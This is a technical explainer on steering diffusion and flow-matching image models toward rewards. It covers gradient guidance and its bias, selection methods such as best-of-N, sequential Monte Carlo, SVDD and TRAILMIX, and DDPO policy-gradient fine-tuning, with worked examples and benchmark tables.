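An obvious remedy is to stop scoring the average. From x_t, draw k finished samples that the base model could reach, score each one, and estimate the value function as

α · log[(1/k) · Σ exp(r(x_0^i)/α)]

This estimator is biased because it takes the logarithm of an average, which is usually larger than the average of the logarithms. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* lists the estimator as unbiased, but only the average inside the brackets is.

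The earlier noisy sample has a one in ten chance of reward 1, and its value at α = 0.2 is 0.55. The estimate averages 0.10 with k = 1 and 0.37 with k = 8. Eight samples include no success 43 percent of the time, which makes the estimate zero, and rarer successes take more samples to detect.

Taking more denoising steps does not help either. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that random errors in the estimates cancel out as the steps get smaller, but the bias remains. In the Gaussian case, they also prove that samples produced with k draws per step stay within a constant times √(log k) of those produced with one draw. Going from 8 draws to a million raises that limit by a factor of only 2.6. The bias does disappear as k goes to infinity, but each draw requires either running the base model from x_t to a finished image or using a second model trained to make that jump in one step.

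Guidance also cannot choose between distant groups of outcomes. The draws from x_t mostly land in the group that x_t belongs to, and the gradient points toward higher reward within that group, even if another group is much better. Dandapanthula and Boffi illustrate this with two equally likely clusters and a reward that is lower by a fixed amount in one of them. The reward is flat within each cluster, so guidance with any finite k leaves the chance of reaching the better cluster at 50 percent. Generating four samples and keeping the best raises it to 94 percent.

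The same thing happened with a realistic reward, the log-odds of a vision-language model answering "Yes" over "No" when asked whether an image clearly showed a neon sign with a certain word. Guiding FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model, with the gradient of this reward raised the score without producing a readable sign, whereas picking the best of several guided images improved the results substantially. A smooth "Yes" probability is therefore not enough to make a vision-language model a good guide.

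In the worst case, no sampler can avoid these errors without taking a prohibitively long time. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves this with a lower bound on the time needed to sample from the correct distribution when restoring an image from noisy linear measurements. Good approximations may still be possible on natural images.

### Scale, timing, memory and artifacts

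There is no default guidance scale. Bansal and colleagues multiplied the gradient by a constant times √(1−a_t) and had to tune the constant for each scorer. With Stable Diffusion they used 6 for matching the style of a picture, 10 for matching a text with CLIP, 100 for object detection, 400 for segmentation and 20,000 for face recognition. These constants reflect the units of each score, so they are a poor guide to which request is harder to meet. A user has to try several scales and look at the images.

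The scale can also vary during sampling. The Gaussian formula above suggests dividing the gradient by α + 2s_t² instead of α, so that guidance is weak while the final image is still uncertain and reaches full strength at the end. Dandapanthula and Boffi propose this method, which they call reward damping and which requires no extra computation. Because s_t² is unknown for real images, users compute it as though the data were Gaussian and tune the assumed spread of the data.

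In tests on FLUX.1, ordinary guidance deleted the welder from a picture of a welder when the reward was brightness inside a circle minus brightness outside it. When the reward was blueness, it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With ImageReward, a learned preference model, it failed to produce the split scene the prompt requested. Damped guidance kept all three features while still reaching high rewards. It matched or beat guidance that used eight draws per step, with an eighth of the computation. The evidence is a small set of example images, so it shows that damping can help but not how often.

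Weakening guidance in the early steps also has a drawback, because those steps determine the image's composition. Guidance toward a color or texture can probably work in the late steps alone. But if the reward depends on which objects appear and where, guiding only the late steps may have little effect.

Memory and time are often the tightest limits. Computing J requires backpropagation through the whole denoising network at every step, which *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) identifies as a major computational burden of diffusion posterior sampling. The same paper notes that the shortcut is least accurate at high noise levels, so the early gradients are unreliable despite the computation they require. Stable Diffusion and FLUX add another stage because they denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder network turns into pixels. The gradient of a reward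 computed on pixels must pass back through the reward model, the decoder and the denoiser. Users can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. They can also replace J with the identity, which avoids backpropagation through the denoiser but adds a further approximation.

The last common failure is the adversarial gradient. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* describes guiding with PickScore on a prompt for a cockatoo in sunglasses. A small scale made no visible difference, and larger scales produced more and more artifacts. The paper proposes training a small guidance network on noisy samples to predict the average of exp(r(x_0)/α), then following the gradient of its logarithm at a fixed scale of 1. This requires a training run, which guiding directly with a finished reward model avoids. But unlike a finished reward model,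 the network can be smoothed during training, here by penalizing gradients that do not match the scores of preferred images. For models that generate an image in one step, the method performed about as well as fine-tuned models with at least 60 percent less computation.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image models already use classifier-free guidance, which involves no reward but is easy to confuse with the methods above. Ho and Salimans train one network on images with labels or captions and randomly blank out the label in some examples, so that the network learns to predict the noise both with the label c and without it. At each sampling step, they combine the two predictions as (1+w) · ε̂(x_t, c) − w · ε̂(x_t). By Bayes' rule, the difference between the predictions is proportional to the gradient of log p(c|x_t), so the sampler behaves roughly as if a separately trained classifier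 were guiding it. The method depends on labelled training data, because the network can only strengthen the effect of a label it has learned. It improves the match between image and prompt but does not specifically target a new reward, such as low file size or one customer's taste. Using it for such a reward would require labelling the training images with their scores and retraining the model. Users often add a reward gradient to a model that already runs with classifier-free guidance.

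### What the methods of 2026 change

Many current models use flow matching, which needs different formulas but no new idea. Let t run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished sample, with x_t = (1−t) · x_0 + t · ε, and let the network predict the velocity u = ε − x_0. The clean estimate is then x_t − t · u(x_t, t), and adding the value function's gradient to the score turns the velocity into

u(x_t, t) − [t/(1−t)] · ∇v_t(x_t)/α

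The factor t/(1−t) grows without limit near pure noise, where the clean estimate is least accurate. Practical methods therefore use their own schedule for the gradient's strength. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* also derives a velocity correction of this kind and estimates it without training.

*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) reduces the computation needed for backpropagation. Like classifier-free guidance, it moves away from a worse prediction, but it uses the reward to construct that prediction. At each step, it scores the clean estimate and backpropagates only as far as the attention logits in one late block of the network. These logits determine how strongly each part of the image draws on the others. RadAG shifts them in the direction that lowers the reward, reruns the last few blocks to get a worse velocity u_bad, and continues sampling with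 u + w · (u − u_bad). In the main setup, the gradient passes through only the last 4 of 25 blocks. This makes the backward pass through the generator more than six times faster than in diffusion posterior sampling and cuts the total time per image by 30 to 40 percent.

Jeon and Kim compared methods on 5,000 captions with FLUX.2-klein, a model that needs only four sampling steps. The comparison includes FreeDoM, which repeats the guided step at some noise levels, and NoiseTilt, which applies the gradient through the sampler's random noise. RadAG+ adds two refinements developed for classifier-free guidance. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2-klein. In each pair of columns, the first score guided the sampling and the second was only measured.

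| Method | PickScore (guiding) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score (guiding) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.9 | 0.296 | 5.29 | 1.07 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | 23.0 | 0.297 | 5.34 | 1.07 |
| FreeDoM | 24.2 | 0.309 | 6.15 | 1.03 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.9 | 0.316 | 6.38 | 1.10 |
| RadAG | 25.3 | 0.321 | 6.52 | 1.11 |
| RadAG+ | 25.8 | 0.326 | 6.73 | 1.10 |

Diffusion posterior sampling barely changed either reward, much like the gradient-guided baseline that failed to raise the aesthetic score in Li and colleagues' experiments. FreeDoM and NoiseTilt raised the aesthetic score by about 0.9 and 1.1 points using the same kind of gradient, so the weak result comes from how diffusion posterior sampling applies the gradient. The settings may explain part of it, because Jeon and Kim kept the rival methods' original settings, and diffusion posterior sampling dates from when samplers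 took hundreds of steps.

The gains in HPSv2 suggest that RadAG did more than exploit quirks of PickScore, although both models derive from CLIP and may share some errors. RadAG took about three times as long as unguided sampling, 1.9 seconds per image against 0.6. It also keeps the shortcut's bias, since Jeon and Kim prove that the reward rises for the clean estimate, not for the finished image.

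Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, attack the bias itself. Its source is the logarithm in the value function, so they leave the logarithm out and follow the gradient of the plain average reward:

∇ E[r(x_0) | x_t]

An average over k samples estimates this without bias if the samples come from the base model's distribution given x_t. In practice they come from a faster approximation, which introduces some bias. The estimator needs only the samples' reward values, not the reward's gradient, so it also works for black-box rewards.

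Takakura and colleagues tested the method on 32 images of a golden-yellow lion. With FLUX.1, it raised the average ImageReward score from 0.05 to 1.66. Li and colleagues' method, which keeps the best of several candidates at each step, reached 0.92, and a method that estimates the ideal guidance, including its logarithm, reached 0.45. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, the method scored only slightly higher than Li and colleagues' method, at 21.90 against 21.84.

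But the plain average is a different target, and it undervalues rare good outcomes when α is small. In a test with two clusters, Steepest Guidance chose the right cluster but did not reproduce the tilted distribution within it. Takakura and colleagues therefore offer a regularized version that adds a multiple of the base model's own score to the guidance and increases the noise in each step. This version came close to the tilted distribution in that test. When they rewarded blueness in images, ImageReward, their proxy for faithfulness to the prompt, also fell less with this version at the same level of blueness.

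## Guiding when the reward has no gradient

Guidance follows the gradient of the value function, which can exist even when the reward has no gradient. The value function averages exp(r(x_0)/α) over the finished samples that x_t could become. A small change to x_t makes some of these samples slightly more likely and others less likely, so the average changes smoothly even if the reward changes only in jumps. The clean-estimate shortcut loses this smoothness because it evaluates the reward at a single estimate of x_0.

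A user with a black-box reward can therefore either estimate the value function from scores and follow the estimate's gradient, or use the scores to choose among several candidates without any gradient.

### A step reward with a smooth value function

Suppose the base model generates single numbers from a standard Gaussian, and the reward is 1 if x_0 exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this reward is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Take α = 1 and a noisy sample halfway through the process:

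x_t = 0.707 · x_0 + 0.707 · ε

Given x_t, the finished sample is Gaussian with mean 0.707 · x_t and standard deviation 0.707. Its chance of exceeding 1 is Φ((0.707 · x_t − 1)/0.707), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Since exp(r) equals e with this probability and 1 otherwise, the value function is

v_t(x_t) = log(1 + (e − 1) · Φ((0.707 · x_t − 1)/0.707))

At x_t = 0.5, the chance of success is 18 percent and the slope of v_t is about 0.34, so guidance pushes the sample upward. The clean estimate at the same point is 0.35, where the reward is 0 and stays 0 under any small change, so the shortcut gives a slope of exactly 0. With the exact gradient and small steps, guidance would raise the share of samples above 1 from 16 percent to 34 percent, the tilted distribution's share at α = 1.

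The slope is useful only while the outcome is uncertain. Near the end of the run, when the noise makes up 1 percent of the sample's variance, the slope at x_t = 0.5 is about 0.00002, because a sample there is very unlikely to cross the threshold. Guidance from a step reward therefore has to act during the early and middle steps.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, give a formula that shows why the reward's derivative is unnecessary. In the notation used here, it is

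∇v_t(x_t)/α = [√a_t/(1−a_t)] · (m(x_t) − x̂_0(x_t))

Here m(x_t) is the average of the possible finished samples, each weighted by exp(r(x_0)/α), and x̂_0(x_t) is their unweighted average. In the example, m is 0.597 and x̂_0 is 0.354. Their difference times 1.414 gives the slope of 0.34. The reward enters only through the weights, so this calculation needs the reward's values but not its gradient.

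### Learning the value function from scores

The direct way to learn a value function is regression. The user runs the base model many times, scores each finished sample, and pairs that score with every noisy sample along the run. Uehara and colleagues then train a network f to minimize

E[(exp(r(x_0)/α) − f(x_t, t))²]

The conditional average, exp(v_t(x_t)/α), minimizes the expected squared error, so α · log f estimates the value function v_t. Backpropagating through f gives the gradient of this estimate.

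Soft Q-learning uses the link between neighboring steps instead: exp(v_t/α) is the average of exp(v_{t−1}/α) over the base model's next step. The loss becomes

E[(exp(v̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) − f(x_t, t))²]

where v̂_{t−1} is the current estimate for the next, cleaner step, and v̂_0 is the reward. The target now contains the randomness of one step and not of the whole remaining run. The drawback is that errors in one step's estimate enter the targets for the noisier steps. Li and colleagues found regression on complete runs more stable and recommend it.

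When α is small, a few samples dominate training under both losses. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 1 and α is 0.05, exp(r/α) ranges from 1 to about 485 million. Li and colleagues therefore fit the reward itself, without the exponential. The network then learns the plain average reward, which undervalues rare successes, as with Steepest Guidance.

A gradient with respect to x_t has no direct meaning when the noisy samples are discrete, as in models that fill in a DNA sequence or a text token by token. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) instead adjusts the logits, from which the model computes its token probabilities. The method draws a group of finished samples from the current prediction, subtracts the group's mean reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then shifts the logits toward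 samples with positive results and away from those with negative results. This requires differentiating the model's own probabilities but not the reward, and it requires no training.

*High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2026) models the reward on finished samples with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates smoothly between scored points. Universal guidance then uses this model's gradient, and one variant steers samples toward the best reward observed so far. The Gaussian process replaces the reward, not the value function, so the method still relies on the clean-estimate shortcut.

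### Training on guided samples

A value function learned from the base model's runs is accurate only for noisy samples like those in the runs, and guidance moves the sampler away from them. According to *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a guided sampler can in the worst case reach some samples exp(R/α) times as often as the base model does, where R is the range of the reward. The value network may have seen almost no such samples in training.

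Their method, SLCD, collects its training data with the guided sampler itself. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose a random step t and run the sampler from pure noise to that step, guided by the current classifier.
2. Finish the run with the unguided base model and score the result.
3. Add the noisy sample and its score to the data from all earlier rounds, and retrain the classifier.

The second step has to switch to the base model because the value function describes what that model would produce from x_t, so only unguided completions give correct labels. The guided first part determines which noisy samples receive labels.

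The classifier predicts a histogram of the final reward. If P_i(x_t, t) is its probability for the bin with reward r_i, the guiding gradient is

∇ log Σ_i P_i(x_t, t) · exp(r_i/α)

Since α appears in this formula but not in the training, the user can change the guidance strength from one image to the next. The histogram also avoids the enormous regression targets that a small α would create.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Oertell and colleagues used four rounds of 1,400 images for the file-size reward. For the LAION aesthetic score, they used eight rounds and about 20,000 images, more than half of them in the first round. The two classifiers take up about 5 and 11 megabytes and take the latent as input, so guidance needs neither the image decoder nor the original reward model. Generating an image took 6.06 seconds with guidance, compared with 5.99 for the base model. The median file size fell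 from 101 kilobytes to 14, partly because the model shrank the subject, moved it toward the edge or simplified the scene.

Oertell and colleagues also prove that SLCD approaches the tilted distribution as the classifier's average error shrinks. They assume that a classifier with accurate probabilities also has an accurate gradient. This is a strong assumption, given that Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier needed a guidance scale of 10 to produce recognizable images.

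### Best-of-N

The simplest way to select is best-of-N, which generates N independent samples, scores them and keeps the best. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the Gaussian example, p is 16 percent, so four samples succeed half the time and eight succeed 75 percent of the time. Best-of-N needs no value function, and the runs can happen in parallel.

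Best-of-N sampling uses the reward only after the images are finished, so a run that was already hopeless halfway through uses as much compute as the winning one. It also returns a single image, so a user who wants four good ones has to generate considerably more than four.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo selects while sampling is still under way. It runs N samples side by side, which the literature calls particles, and from time to time replaces weak particles with copies of strong ones. The basic version has five steps:

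1. Draw N particles from Gaussian noise and give each a weight of 1.
2. Move every particle one denoising step with the base model.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by exp([v̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − v̂_t(x_t)]/α), where v̂ is an estimate of the value function.
4. Compute the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. If it falls below a threshold, draw N particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights to 1.
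5. Repeat from the second step until the samples are finished.

Often, v̂ is the reward of the clean estimate. The method never takes its gradient, so it works with any black-box reward that can score a clean estimate. Over a whole run, the intermediate values in a particle's weight cancel, as they do for the ideal steps, leaving exp(r(x_0)/α) and the term for the starting noise. Poor intermediate estimates therefore make the method inefficient, but with enough particles it still approaches the tilted distribution.

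*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) generalizes this scheme as Feynman–Kac steering. The weights at each step, called potentials, can be any positive factors whose product over the run equals exp(r(x_0)/α). *SteerX* (2025), which applies the method to 3D scenes, states the condition in this form. The potentials can be based on differences in estimated value, or all but the last can be set to 1, which postpones all selection to the end, much like best-of-N. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow-matching models, with either random or deterministic steps. With deterministic steps, however, copies of a particle remain identical to the end, so resampling discards candidates without creating new ones.

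The sampler can also draw each particle's next step from a distribution other than the base model's. Uehara and colleagues suggest proposing each step with gradient guidance from an approximate, differentiable model of the reward, then weighting it with the exact black-box reward. If the proposed step has probability density q(x_{t−1} | x_t), multiplying the weight by p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t)/q(x_{t−1} | x_t) corrects for the different distribution.

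With few particles, the whole set often collapses onto a single ancestor. Suppose four particles have gained 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in estimated value. At α = 1 their effective sample size is 3.8, and all four have a good chance of surviving. At α = 0.1 the best particle has 93 percent of the weight and the effective sample size is 1.2, so most or all of the next set will be copies of it. If the estimate was wrong, the better candidates are permanently lost. Uehara and colleagues point out that keeping the effective sample size high does not solve the problem, because it measures only how equal the weights are and can be high even when the particles are nearly identical.

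*VASR* (2026) addresses the randomness in the resampling draw. Independent draws can give a strong particle many more or fewer copies than its weight implies. Systematic resampling instead picks particles at evenly spaced points along the cumulative weights, which keeps each particle's number of copies within one of its expected value. Systematic resampling cannot preserve variety when one particle has nearly all the weight. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also objects that when requests arrive one at a time with different prompts, only one particle is useful, however many the sampler ran.

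### Selecting at every step for each sample

SVDD, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids competition between samples. At each denoising step, it treats every sample separately:

1. Draw M candidates for x_{t−1} from the base model's step.
2. Estimate the value of each candidate.
3. Choose one candidate with probability proportional to exp(v̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α), and discard the rest.

SVDD approximates the ideal step by picking from a short list of M candidates. At α = 0 it always takes the candidate with the highest value, a setting Li and colleagues often recommend. They suggest an M between 5 and 20. One version of SVDD learns the value function by regression, while the other scores the clean estimate instead, so it needs no training.

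The table gives median rewards. Li and colleagues used M = 20 for images and M = 10 for the other tasks, and gave best-of-N about the same computing time as SVDD. The docking scores are for the protein PARP1, and the RNA reward predicts how actively cells would translate a sequence into protein. The SLCD results come from Oertell and colleagues, who report the same figures as Li and colleagues for the other methods.

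| Method | File size (KB, lower is better) | Aesthetic score | Docking score | RNA translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 101 | 5.62 | 7.15 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-N | 71 | 6.11 | 10.00 | 0.91 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 60 | 6.02 | 6.90 | 0.76 |
| SVDD, learned value | 54 | 5.70 | 12.00 | 1.04 |
| SVDD, clean estimate | 51 | 6.14 | 11.40 | 1.21 |
| SLCD | 14 | 6.31 | – | 1.31 |

SVDD clearly beat best-of-N on file size, docking and RNA, but on the aesthetic score one version of SVDD led by only 0.03 and the other was well behind. Sequential Monte Carlo did worse than the unguided model on docking. Uehara and colleagues therefore prefer SVDD for pure reward maximization. They consider the choice less clear at moderate α, where sequential Monte Carlo has the advantage of dropping poor samples entirely. The two methods can be combined by choosing among M candidates for each particle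 and then resampling across particles.

SVDD repeats its extra computation for every image. With M = 20, each sample requires about 20 times the base model's computation, or 20 times the memory if the candidates run in parallel. SLCD generated 5,600 images to learn the file-size reward and then added about 1 percent to the time per image. Not counting the time spent training the small classifier, SLCD uses less total computation than SVDD after about 300 images.

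### Better estimates of where a sample is heading

Selection during sampling requires judging unfinished samples, but the clean estimate is unreliable in the early steps that fix an image's composition. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimate is essentially random in those steps, even for a simple two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) reports that learned value functions are also unreliable in the early steps.

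Jain and colleagues use the rewards of finished samples to correct early estimates. Their method stores past runs as a tree, in which each noisy sample branches into several possible next steps. Every new run follows promising branches, adds a new one and continues to a finished sample. The method then uses that sample's reward to update the value of each noisy sample along the path, applying the same relation between neighboring steps as soft Q-learning. In text-to-image tests, a variant that searches for the single best image matched best-of-N with as little as a fifth of the computation.

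*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAILMIX as an extension of Feynman–Kac steering. At a few checkpoints, TRAILMIX runs a handful of coarse denoising steps from each particle to produce a rough finished image, scores this preview and returns to the original noisy sample. The preview shows details that a blurry clean estimate lacks.

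TRAILMIX also sets the strength of selection automatically. If s_i is the preview's score and β stands for 1/α, particle i receives the weight

exp(β · s_i − h_i)

where h_i is the value of β · s that the particle inherited from the previous checkpoint. Subtracting it prevents the same advantage from counting twice. At each checkpoint, TRAILMIX picks the smallest β for which the weighted average score reaches a target. Prompts that the base model handles well therefore lead to little selection, and harder prompts to more.

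Gourabathina and colleagues tested how well images matched their prompts. They steered sampling with ImageReward but graded the final images with separate models, so a method could not win merely by exploiting ImageReward. GenEval checks objects, counts, positions and colors. The RareBench column covers prompts that combine several unusual objects. Both scores run from 0 to 100. All the selection methods except best-of-8 used four particles or candidates. The last two columns give the computation per prompt.

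| Method | GenEval, SD 1.4 | GenEval, SDXL | RareBench, SDXL | Denoiser evaluations | Reward queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 45.3 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| SVDD, clean estimate | 47.5 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 794 | 396 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 53.0 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 52.2 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 916 | 5 |
| Best-of-4 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| Best-of-8 | 56.3 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
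| TRAILMIX | 56.3 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

Best-of-4 beat both SVDD and Feynman–Kac steering with the same amount of denoising and far fewer reward queries, whereas SVDD beat best-of-N in Li and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the rewards differ. A blurry estimate of the clean image already gives some idea of its file size, but it may not show whether there are three birds or four. Li and colleagues also measured the same reward they optimized, and they used 20 candidates for images instead of four.

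TRAILMIX matched best-of-8 on GenEval with 42 percent fewer denoiser evaluations and clearly beat it on unusual combinations. It also beat best-of-N and Feynman–Kac steering at every particle count from 4 to 64, but did worse than both with two particles. If the reward is a slow simulation, TRAILMIX's 12 reward queries may matter more than the savings in denoising, and best-of-8 may be the better choice.

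### Moving samples toward the best one

Kim and colleagues' method, Best-of-N Guidance, uses scores to steer the particles without copying or discarding any. At each step it computes the clean estimate of every particle, scores them all and finds the best, x̂_best. It then adds to each particle's score function a term proportional to

x̂_best − x̂_0(x_t)

This pulls every other particle toward the current best particle, which continues unguided. The term has the same form as the formula for the value function's gradient, with x̂_best in place of the reward-weighted average m(x_t).

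Kim and colleagues show that this replacement follows from an importance-sampling estimate of m(x_t) as α approaches 0. In that limit, the estimate ignores how likely x_t is to become the leading image. The method is therefore a heuristic for finding high rewards and should not be expected to reproduce the tilted distribution at a given α.

Best-of-N Guidance works well with small budgets. With four samples from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 random denoising steps, the best image had an ImageReward score of 0.74 for best-of-N, 0.83 for sequential Monte Carlo and 0.89 for Best-of-N Guidance. The GenEval score, which was not used to guide sampling, was 52.5 for best-of-N and 55.5 for Best-of-N Guidance. The advantage was smaller on stronger models. On SDXL, sequential Monte Carlo had a slightly higher ImageReward score than Best-of-N Guidance with the same sampler, and best-of-N had a higher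 GenEval score with 50 DDIM steps. With HPSv2 as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score of the best of four images barely changed, from 0.287 to 0.288.

The larger benefit is that all the images improve. The average ImageReward of four images rose from 0.00 to 0.51, and generating them took 8.1 seconds instead of 7.1. Gradient-based universal guidance reached 0.33 in 58 seconds and needed three times the memory. A gradient-free method can therefore be better even when the reward is differentiable. The user still has to find out which steps to guide for each new model.

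### When good samples are rare

Selection can only choose from what the base model proposes. If one run in a thousand succeeds, best-of-8 finds a success less than 1 percent of the time, and a 50 percent chance of finding one takes 693 runs. Sequential Monte Carlo and SVDD improve on this only if the value estimate can identify promising candidates early. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that when nearly all particles are in regions of low reward, a few of them receive most of the weight and the estimates become very noisy.

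The remedy is to change the proposals before selecting among them. Wang and colleagues multiply the base model's step probabilities by a learned function of the next noisy sample, which they call a twisting function. The ideal twisting function is exp(v_t/α), which makes each step the ideal step toward the tilted distribution. All the particles then receive equal weights, so selection is unnecessary. With an imperfect function, the weights correct the remaining error.

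Learning this function from rare successes is unstable, so Wang and colleagues learn it over several rounds. Each round reweights the sampled runs only part of the way toward the tilted distribution, limiting the KL divergence from the current sampler, and then fits the next twisting function to the reweighted runs. Successes become more common each round, so later rounds have more to learn from. The first round still needs runs with different rewards. If every run scores 0, all the weights are equal and provide no signal for training the function. SLCD's classifier would fail for the same reason.

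## Fine-tuning with policy gradients

Selecting among candidates during sampling requires extra computation for every new image. Policy-gradient fine-tuning does the extra computation in advance by changing the model's weights, so the fine-tuned model generates images at its ordinary speed.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and eventually receives a reward. Black and colleagues fit denoising into this scheme as follows:

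- The state is the prompt c, the step t and the noisy sample x_t.
- The action is the next sample, x_{t−1}.
- The policy, which is the rule for choosing actions, is the model's own denoising step p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), where θ stands for the weights.
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero at every earlier step.

The model's draw of x_{t−1} completely determines the next state, so there is no outside environment to learn about.

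It would seem simpler to treat the whole run as a single decision, with a prompt going in and an image coming out. But a policy gradient needs the probability of each action under the current weights, and the probability of a finished image is

p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x_0 | x_1, c) dx_1 … dx_T

This integral runs over every sequence of noisy samples that could have led to the image, and nobody can compute it. A single step is just a Gaussian:

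log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

After a run, x_t and x_{t−1} are both known, so one evaluation of the network gives this number exactly.

Reward-weighted regression, an earlier method, treats the whole denoising run as one decision. It generates images and continues ordinary denoising training on them, weighting each image by a function of its reward r, such as exp(βr), where β is a constant. The denoising loss is only a bound on the log-probability of the finished image, so the method maximizes the reward approximately.

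### Deriving the gradient

Let τ stand for a whole run, from x_T to x_0. The expected reward is the integral of p_θ(τ) · r(x_0, c) over all runs. The reward function does not contain the weights, so the derivative applies only to p_θ(τ). Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the result is again an average over runs:

∇_θ E[r] = E[r(x_0, c) · ∇_θ log p_θ(τ)]

The probability of a run is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. The starting noise does not depend on the weights and drops out:

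∇_θ E[r] = E[r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. For a Gaussian step, each term in the sum is (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)/σ_t² multiplied by the derivative of μ_θ with respect to the weights. An update therefore moves the predicted mean toward the sample the model drew, and moves it further when the reward is higher. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier, any function that returns a number can serve as the reward.

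### One update by hand

Suppose the model draws x in one step from a Gaussian with variance 1, and its only weight is the mean μ, which starts at 0. With the step reward from the previous section, which is 1 if x exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, the initial expected reward is 0.159. The reward's derivative with respect to x is zero almost everywhere, so a method that follows it would leave μ unchanged.

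The policy gradient needs the derivative of log p with respect to μ, which is x − μ, or simply x at the start. Averaging the reward times x gives

∫ x · φ(x) dx, from x = 1 to infinity, = φ(1) = 0.242

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This is also the derivative of the expected reward, because a small increase in μ carries probability across the threshold at exactly this rate. An update with a learning rate of 1 moves μ to 0.242 and raises the expected reward to 0.224.

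In practice, the average is estimated from samples, so it is noisy. A draw of 1.4 contributes 1.4, and a draw of 0.3 contributes nothing. The contribution of one draw has a standard deviation of 0.58, more than twice the gradient. With 256 draws, the standard error falls to 0.037.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward reduces the noise further. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log p averages to zero. With the average reward of 0.159 as the baseline, the standard error for 256 draws is 0.031. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Failures now also contribute to the gradient. For example, a draw of −0.8 has an advantage of −0.159, and the product of the two is positive, so the draw pushes μ upward.

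### DDPO

The formula holds only for samples from the current weights, so it allows one update per batch of images. Generating images is slow, and Black and colleagues wanted several updates from each batch. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), corrects for the outdated samples with the ratio

ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where p_old is the model that generated the batch. Each step's gradient term is multiplied by its ratio. The correction becomes unreliable as the two models drift apart, so DDPO borrows a safeguard from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With A as the advantage and ε as a small clip range, it maximizes the average of

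min(ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip restricts the ratio to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If a sample had a positive advantage and its step is already more than a factor of 1 + ε likelier than before, the expression is flat and the sample stops pushing. The same happens to a sample with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. In the one-number example, moving μ from 0 to 0.242 makes the draw of 1.4 likelier by a factor of 1.36, so with a clip range of 0.2 it would have no further effect.

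In 2023, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps to generate each image. Each round generated 256 images and made four updates, each on 64 images. The clip range was 0.0001, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. They normalized rewards separately for each prompt, using a running mean and standard deviation. Without this, an image would get a positive advantage merely because its prompt was easy.

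The DDPO experiments used rewards for small file size, large file size and the LAION aesthetic score, with animal names as prompts. DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three for the same number of reward queries. Reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 images per round, which could explain part of the difference. Collecting fewer images more often helped it up to a point, but it never matched DDPO. DDPO did slightly better with several updates per batch than with one. For the prompt "wolf", 20,000 reward queries raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63, a larger gain than universal guidance achieved.

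A fourth reward compared LLaVA's description of the image with the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as "riding a bike". After fine-tuning, the images matched their prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, an unintended change. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data shows animals doing human activities mostly in illustrations, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

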